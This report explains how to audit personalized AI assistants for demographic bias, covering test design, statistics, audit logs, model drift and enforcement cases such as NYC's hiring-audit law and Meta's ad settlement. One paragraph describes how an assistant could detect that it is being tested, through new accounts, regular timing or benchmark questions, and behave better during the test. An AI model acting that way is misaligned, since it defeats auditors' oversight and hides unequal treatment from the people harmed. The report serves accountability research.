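People can also overlook bias that matches their own assumptions. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 people to compare cases from their atlas and choose which most needed review. In one case, AI agents playing women were more likely than those playing men to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look overly fearful, while another found it realistic. Interviews are therefore better for finding what to test than for deciding whether the system treats groups differently.

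### How the choice of cue changes the result

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of telling a model who the user is. Four gave a name or an explicit description, in the system prompt or the user's message. The other two supplied earlier chats, written by real people or by AI. The study then compared answers by age, gender and ethnicity on eight sets of questions, making 24 comparisons for each type of cue. The tests covered seven models and produced more than 10 million answers.

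Only one of the 24 comparisons showed a significant difference between groups when names were in the system prompt, but 20 did when explicit descriptions were in the user's message. An auditor's conclusion about bias would therefore depend heavily on which method they used.

Chats by real people, the most realistic cue, produced significant differences in nine comparisons. Only two of those nine showed exactly the same differences under any other cue. The direction of a difference sometimes changed with the cue too. When judging personal conflicts, models tended to be more accurate for Black users than for White users when given earlier chats, but less accurate when the prompt stated the user's race.

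Weeber and colleagues think models treat an explicit description as a sign that the user wants a tailored answer. Their result for real chats is less certain. They used only five conversations for each group and did not control for topic, so some of the nine differences may reflect what those few people talked about.

The seven models are now old, but *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in tests that included GPT-5.2. The study measured how each demographic cue changed a model's answers across 14.8 million prompts. The changes for Black and White users were almost identical when the type of cue was the same, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation between different types of cue for users of the same race averaged only 0.66.

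In a lawsuit, the retailer's expert could therefore test names and find no gap, while Ben's expert could test explicit descriptions and find a large one, and both could be honest. The court should give more weight to tests that use the kind of information the assistant receives, such as past purchases and stored notes.

### A framework for comparing audits

Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, propose a common framework for this research. Most bias tests examine how a model treats people it describes or ranks, such as job applicants. Their framework examines how it treats the person who is typing. It distinguishes three types of user signal:

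- **Implicit markers**, such as a name or neighborhood.
- **Writing style and dialect**, which every message contains.
- **Stated identity**, such as "I am gay" or "I was diagnosed with depression".

An assistant with memory can collect all three. The framework then sets out five principles for designing a test:

1. Keep the request the same and change only the signal. If the signal is a dialect, the wording has to change but the meaning should not.
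2. Use signals that occur in real conversations.
3. Test signals separately and in combination.
4. Copy the way people really use the system, with several turns of conversation where possible.
5. Measure several outcomes, because unequal treatment may not show up in any single one.

The first two principles can conflict. People from different backgrounds often phrase the same request differently, so using identical wording removes a difference normally present in the assistant's input. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend that each study state which principle it prioritizes.

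They sort outcomes into five groups, which would apply to the heater like this:

| Outcome group | What the auditor compares | Possible difference |
|---|---|---|
| Language quality | Vocabulary, length and sentence structure | Anna gets a detailed answer and Ben gets one line |
| Stance and framing | Warmth, caution and confidence | The assistant is friendly to Anna and patronizing to Ben |
| Content coverage | Which information the answer includes | Only Anna gets the bedroom warning |
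| Factual consistency | Whether the stated facts change | Ben gets the wrong figure for the heater's power |
| Numerical outcomes | Prices, salaries and other figures | Anna gets $80 and Ben gets $95 |

The researchers tested the framework with Chilean names, which can indicate gender and social status. They asked three models for advice in Spanish in nine areas, introducing the user each time with "My name is" and a full name. Most differences were small and not significant, and the clearest were in employment advice.

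There, GPT-4o mini used a more positive tone with high-status names, by 0.48 standard deviations. An AI judge also rated those answers as more helpful, by 0.26 standard deviations. With low-status names, the model used more cautious words, such as "perhaps", but also more emphatic ones, such as "definitely". Qwen-2.5 instead used a more positive tone with low-status names, by 0.37 standard deviations. The newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone, caution or emphasis. If the retailer changes its model, an earlier audit may therefore be wrong even about which group gets the friendlier answers.

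The employment result needs a further test. The researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons across all areas, models and measures, so employment may have stood out partly by chance. The AI judge's helpfulness scores had a correlation of only 0.42 with human ratings. Many of the low-status surnames were from the Mapuche, an Indigenous people, so the test could not separate social status from ethnicity. Abeliuk and colleagues accept this limitation because real names signal both.

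### Separating the profile from chance

Two answers to the same question can differ by chance alone. Wang, Baumann and colleagues asked every question five times with personalization off. Two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8 percent of the time in a chat app and 96.9 percent of the time through the API. So in about five of every 100 pairs from an app, one answer was right and the other wrong, with no difference in the user to explain it.

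Auditors can repeat the same request many times with each profile and compare how often a given warning appears. Suppose the assistant includes the bedroom warning 95 percent of the time with Anna's profile and 60 percent with Ben's. About 25 repeats with each profile would usually be enough to detect the gap.

Each customer's warning rate is more informative than how often the two customers' answers disagree. Two answers to Ben would disagree about the warning 48 percent of the time, while one answer to Anna and one to Ben would disagree 41 percent of the time. The 41 percent figure alone is therefore not strong evidence that the two customers are treated differently.

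The repeats need some care:

- The tester should alternate between the profiles, or send both requests at once, so that an update affects both equally.
- Each repeat should start from a fresh copy of the profile, because the assistant may remember the previous attempt.
- Each profile needs several accounts, in case one of them is part of an A/B test.

An outsider can follow these steps with sock puppet accounts but not with Ben's own account. Only the company could rerun his original request with one fact changed, and only if it had kept the right records.

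### How many answers does an audit need?

Repeats can show that the assistant treats two profiles differently. A claim about two groups needs many users from each. Suppose the assistant gives the warning to 50 percent of one group and 55 percent of another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, an auditor needs this many independent answers from each group:

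n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Detecting a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many answers.

Ten answers from one user are not independent, because the same profile influenced all of them. If the correlation between answers from the same user is 0.2, the auditor must multiply the number of answers needed under independence by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. The auditor then needs about 4,370 answers from each group, or 437 users with ten answers each. Asking each user more questions doesn't help much, since even with 100 answers per user, the auditor would still need about 325 users in each group.

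Wang and colleagues had 100 people from each demographic group for each chatbot. With ten answers per person and the same correlation, a study of that size could reliably detect only gaps of about 10 percentage points or more. A 5-point gap could still exist if the study found no significant difference.

An auditor who treats each user's ten answers as independent, when they are in fact correlated, would get a false alarm about 24 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

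Testing many outcomes also produces false alarms. If an auditor compares 20 measures at the 5 percent level and the groups don't differ on any of them, on average one will still look significant. If the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. The auditor can choose one or two main measures in advance, or use a stricter threshold for all 20. Dividing the 5 percent threshold by 20, for example, would raise the number of independent answers needed per group from 1,560 to about 2,970.

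### Rules, costs and systems that recognize a test

A platform's terms of service may forbid automated accounts, even for research. Morosini and colleagues worked with a law clinic and relied on an American ruling, *Sandvig v. Barr*, which they read as allowing researchers to break such terms. But that case concerned criminal law on computer access, so a company might still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. A consumer group that can't afford lawyers may decide not to risk it.

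The cost of an audit depends on the method. Wang and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour. At that rate, if ten prompts take half an hour, 874 participants would cost about $5,200, before recruitment fees and staff time. A university could afford that once, but a consumer group might struggle to repeat it after every update. Sock puppets are cheaper per answer, but they are slow if the tester avoids overloading the service. At 150 requests every three hours, the pace Wang, Baumann and colleagues set themselves, collecting the same 8,740 answers would take more than a week.

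Audits can also affect people who never agreed to take part. A donated chat may describe the donor's children or a friend's illness. Artificial accounts on a social network interact with real people, so the accounts on X never posted anything. Testers should also avoid asking volunteers to paste in questions about debt or suicide, since the assistant might store the topic and use it later.

A company could also program its system to behave better when it detects a test. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions during official tests. An assistant could check for new accounts, unnaturally regular timing or questions copied from a well-known benchmark. Even if the company doesn't intend to cheat, the assistant may treat a new account differently from one with years of purchases. Testers can make their accounts look more natural, though this requires more deception.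 They can also give some of the same prompts to real users, and distrust the sock puppets' results if the two differ greatly.

### What should count as fair?

Identical answers are the wrong standard for many customers, including those without disabilities. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea may not be an emergency for most men but are heart attack symptoms for many women.

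One alternative is individual fairness, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012. It requires a system to treat similar people similarly. For two customers with profiles u and u′ who ask the same question q, it can be written as:

D(P(y | q, u), P(y | q, u′)) ≤ L × d(u, u′)

D measures how much the probabilities of the possible answers differ between the customers. The distance d measures how much the customers differ in ways that matter to the question, and L sets how much D may increase with d. If Anna and Ben both want to put the heater in a small bedroom, and nothing else about them affects the danger, then d is zero. They should have the same chance of a warning, so rates of 95 and 60 percent would fail the test.

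Deciding what belongs in d is difficult. The retailer could argue that Ben's habit of buying expensive products is a relevant difference when it sets his price. Ben would say that only the cost of serving him matters. The formula doesn't determine who is right, so the auditor has to choose the relevant differences before the test and defend the choice.

Under counterfactual fairness, a person should receive the same treatment he would have received if he belonged to another group. Tonneau and colleagues apply this standard only to questions where race and gender should not affect the answer, such as whether an employer has broken the law on overtime pay. Paired requests are a good way to test for it. But an assistant could pass and still deny Ben a warning because he writes short messages, which would count against it under individual fairness.

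The best standard for advice is probably equal quality, judged by how well each answer serves the person who received it. The judge therefore needs to know something about that person. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2026) reports that evaluators who didn't know the users' circumstances rated the same health and finance advice as significantly safer than evaluators who did. But giving evaluators those details means the users lose some privacy. Abeliuk and colleagues add that current methods for reducing bias can't distinguish differences caused by a user's status from sensible adaptation.

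A shopping assistant probably needs a separate standard for each part of its answer. Every customer who asks about the same use of a heater should get the essential safety information. Recommendations can differ if they serve each customer equally well. For prices, the retailer could list the factors it uses, as insurers do, and an auditor could then test whether anything else changes the price.

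## What records would let a regulator check a personalized system over time?

Outside tests can show how the retailer's assistant treats different kinds of customer today, but not why Ben got no warning months ago, because the model, its instructions and his profile have probably changed since. A regulator could find out why only if the retailer and its suppliers had kept the right records.

### Reconstructing one answer

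To reconstruct Ben's answer, a regulator would need his exact question, the full reply and the time, as well as these records:

| Record | What it could explain | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings, such as how much randomness the software allows | Whether an update came between Anna's question and Ben's | Provider |
| System prompt and safety filters | Whether a rule for all customers removed the warning | Retailer and provider |
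| Earlier messages, stored notes and product data in the context | Whether Ben's profile changed the answer | The company that runs the memory |
| Experiment group | Whether Ben was in an A/B test | Retailer |
| Inputs and output of the pricing program | Why he paid $95 | Retailer or its pricing supplier |

The log has to preserve the notes as they were when Ben asked. A link to his current profile would be useless if the assistant has since rewritten it.

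*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that records both technical events, such as an edited prompt, and human decisions, such as who approved the edit and on what conditions. The decisions matter because a prompt shows what the retailer told the model to do, but not whether anyone had objected that the instruction was dangerous.

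Each log entry includes a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match, which exposes the tampering. A company that controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so an outsider should hold a copy of the latest one. Even with that copy, the codes can't reveal an entry that was false from the start.

A provider and a retailer could link their logs without sharing everything. The provider would give the retailer a signed reference to the provider's log entry, along with a few harmless details such as the version number. An auditor could later check that the reference matches the entry. Ojewale and colleagues built a small program to demonstrate the log, but they have not studied how auditors would use it. AI developers often treat documentation as optional, according to Verma and colleagues, so many companies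 would have few existing records to build on.

### Replaying the request with one fact changed

A log records what happened and in what order, but not what caused it. To find the cause, an investigator can use counterfactual replay, which means rerunning the recorded request with one fact about the user changed and everything else kept the same.

Suppose the investigator runs Ben's request 100 times with the note "never wants safety warnings" and 100 times without it. The warning is missing from 40 replies with the note and 5 replies without it. If those rates are accurate, the note was responsible for at least 35 of every 40 missing warnings, or about 88 percent. That would be strong evidence that the note caused the omission in Ben's case, but Ben would still have to show that a warning would have prevented the fire.

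Replay works best when the fact being tested is a single note that the investigator can delete. It is much harder to test whether Ben's ethnicity mattered, because the system may have inferred it from his name, phrasing and purchases together. Long conversations are also hard to replay, because a different first reply might have led Ben to ask a different second question.

The replay poses a high privacy risk because the investigator needs everything the model received, which may include details of Ben's health or his family's problems. The investigator could reduce this risk by running the replay on the company's servers and taking away only the results.

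Replay also requires the original model. If the provider has retired it, the investigator can run the request on its successor, but the results will show only how the successor behaves.

### How quickly does an audit go out of date?

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports an audit repeated over 13 months, using 248,400 requests to models from five providers. Each model read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same within each comparison, but the founder's name varied by gender and origin. The founder's university was also either elite, such as Harvard, or less prestigious, such as the University of Utah.

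The bias persisted across tests in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 runs of the original pitch. In October, Facchini also tried six models on six pitches each. The advantage was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Of the four models that Facchini tested in 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name the following September, and OpenAI plans to shut it down in January 2027. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and a hosting company had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service used for the audit.

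GPT-4.1 had also changed, although the prompts were identical. Its average advantage for elite founders fell from €16,950 to €12,966, and an advantage for French names disappeared. Together, the nine effects in the audit differed between the two years by more than chance would explain, but no single change passed the strictest test. Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI altered how it ran the model or replaced it, partly because the 2025 data don't record which model answered.

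Between two versions of DeepSeek, bias increased in which founders got funded but decreased in how much they received. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the gap in amounts fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who measured only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

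A version name may not reveal every change. The elite advantage with Claude Fable 5.1 grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks under the same name, though Facchini repeated the run only once, so this could be normal variation. In a clearer case, Google announced in a changelog on October 8, 2026, that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the model's responses did not mention the switch.

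Facchini also read the public documents of the five providers and the hosting company. Their stated notice periods ranged from zero to six months, and no contract guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice of a model's retirement when their policies stated six, though OpenAI's policy allows less for safety or compliance reasons.

Facchini proposes that every response identify the model version that produced it, and that a retirement, redirect or other change trigger a new audit. Regulators could also test a provider's successive models together, since a bias may persist from one model to the next.

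Audits triggered by changes make more sense than yearly ones, but a retailer might edit its prompt every week. It could run a short, fixed set of tests after each edit, and again every month to catch unannounced changes. It could reserve full audits for when it adopts a new model or redesigns the memory.

### Would a shopping assistant change in the same way?

Facchini's results apply only partly to consumer systems. The requests included no system prompt, memory or chat history, and the models judged founders rather than serving customers. Where someone studied is not usually a protected characteristic, and an investor might defend a preference for Harvard graduates. The study is therefore not evidence that shopping assistants favor those graduates, or that they discriminate at all.

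Facchini shows that a company can get different results from a system it hasn't changed, because the provider controls the model. A retailer that rents its model has the same problem. A personalized assistant also rewrites its notes about customers, so an audit of it might become outdated sooner, but Facchini did not test this.

### New York City's yearly hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish the results and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The auditor compares the tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law doesn't set a score the tool must reach. Auditors can pool data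 from several employers, so the result may not describe any one of them.

Few employers have published audit reports. Researchers found them from about 5 percent of the employers they checked, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found only 44 public reports, covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500.

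A missing report doesn't prove a violation, because the law covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers decide whether theirs do. But most of the published audits were favorable, and *Null Compliance* suggests that employers withhold the others. A report that shows bias could help a rejected applicant sue, so a lawyer might reasonably advise an employer to risk a fine rather than publish it.

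The city did little to stop this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer protection agency had found one potential violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 in the same group, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

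A similar law for shopping assistants should require companies to send every result to a regulator, as UK insurers do with their pricing data. This would make it harder to hide a bad result by not publishing it.

### Monitoring Meta's housing ads

According to the US Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta's 2022 settlement with the department required it to build a new system to reduce disparities in who saw housing ads, and to keep measuring and correcting them. The government had accused Meta of using algorithms that relied partly on protected characteristics to choose who saw those ads. Meta also paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum available.

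For each ad, the system compares each group's share of the views the ad received with that group's share of all ad views among the people eligible to see it:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − actual share|

If women account for 50 percent of eligible views and 60 percent of actual views, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or 10 percent. That is the share of the ad's views that Meta would have to move from women to men.

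Meta corrects the gap through the auction that decides which ad a person sees. The system raises or lowers an ad's bid for a particular viewer if it predicts that this will shrink the gap (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*). The part that adjusts the bid does not receive the viewer's sex or race. To measure gaps by race, Meta estimates each group's share from surnames and postcodes.

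The settlement set targets for the share of ads that had to stay within a given variance. For example, 91.7 percent of housing ads with more than 1,000 views had to have a variance by sex of no more than 10 percent. Meta met every target from May to August 2024, and 95.1 percent of those housing ads were within the limit, according to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Guidehouse was the independent reviewer, but Meta had proposed and paid for it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse received totals for each ad, not data on individual users, so it could check Meta's calculations much better than the counts behind them.

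Imana and colleagues found weaknesses in the targets. Meta can reduce variance by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few people, or to fewer people in the group that sees it most. Because every ad counts equally, Meta could also meet the targets while leaving the largest campaigns uncorrected. The researchers ran pairs of identical ads with and without Meta's system. The system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. They also tested splitting an ad's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

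A regulator could set similar targets for how often an assistant gives safety warnings. It would also need to set a minimum rate, or the retailer could close the gap between Anna's 95 percent and Ben's 60 percent by warning everyone 60 percent of the time.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. Ebadolahi (2025) notes in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that it applies to ads that advertisers label as belonging to these categories, though Meta also looks for ads they failed to label. The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. That date has passed, so unless the parties extended the settlement, no court now requires Meta to meet the targets.

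### Data access for researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators demand data and explanations of algorithms from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request data that isn't public, if they need it to study systemic risks such as discrimination or harm to consumer protection. The European Commission's detailed rules give examples of what researchers may request, including data used to personalize recommendations, results of A/B tests, and prices.

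Researchers could use these data to find out things they can't learn from sock puppets, such as whether a marketplace's real customers get worse recommendations in poorer districts. But a platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers also get only the data the platform has kept, and they have no general right to rerun its model. Article 40 would not cover Ben's retailer, because a retailer that sells only its own products isn't an online platform.

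Platforms don't always cooperate. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### Answering for someone else's model

The retailer is often responsible for the assistant because it deals with the customer and chose to use the system. This is convenient for Ben, who shouldn't have to work out which company supplied which part. But usually only the provider can inspect the model, keep an old version running or find out when it changed.

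A contract can give the retailer some of the control it lacks. It could require the provider to:

- supply a fixed version and give six months' notice before changing it or its safety filters
- identify the version in every response
- keep its own logs for an agreed period and help with investigations
- make a retired model available for replays
- pay a share of any compensation if a change it failed to announce caused the harm

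A large bank might get these terms, but a small retailer probably has to accept the provider's standard contract. An individual customer has even less influence over the provider, so legislators could make some of these terms compulsory, starting with notice and version records.

Anthropic promises in its documentation to preserve its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, for as long as the company exists. An investigator could in principle use them to replay a request later, but would also need the original settings and safety filters. A retailer could instead run an open-weight model on its own servers and freeze it, though it would have to maintain the model itself. A retailer that stays with a provider can replay disputed requests during the notice period before the provider retires the model.

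### How long should a company keep the logs?

The reason to keep logs for years is that harm can take a long time to discover. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and only for high-risk systems, but an injured customer in the EU can sue up to three years after discovering what happened. If the retailer deletes all its logs after six months, Ben may be unable to prove a valid claim.

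However, a complete log of an assistant's conversations would be a detailed record of customers' private lives. Hackers could steal it, and the retailer's marketing department might want to use it. The log would also conflict with data minimization, and EU law limits both how much personal data companies may collect and how long they may keep it. Ben could delete a note about his depression, and the log might still keep it for ten years.

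The retailer can reduce the conflict by storing different records for different periods. Model versions, prompts and approvals normally contain no customer data, so the retailer could keep them for ten years. It might keep conversations about product safety for three years and most others for a few months, unless a customer complains.

The retailer could instead give Ben a signed copy of the conversation and the notes behind it, and keep only a code calculated from the file. If he sues, he can produce the file, and the code will prove that nobody altered it. This protects his privacy well, but the retailer can't reconstruct the conversation from the code, so Ben has no evidence if he loses his copy.

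A regulator can look for differences between groups using a random sample of chats. If the retailer handles a million chats a year and keeps a random 1 percent, it has 10,000. If each comes from a different customer, that is enough to detect a difference between a rate of 50 percent in one group and 55 percent in another, provided that each group makes up at least 16 percent of the sample. But any particular chat of Ben's has only a 1 percent chance of being in the sample.

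Companies can also add random noise to group totals so nobody can work out an individual's data. Meta did this with its estimates of race, and Guidehouse found that the noise could affect the results, though not enough to change its conclusion.

For Ben, the best combination is probably a signed copy that he keeps and a log that the retailer keeps, with most chats deleted from the log after a short time. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording who opens the log as well, which would let a regulator check whether the marketing department has read it.
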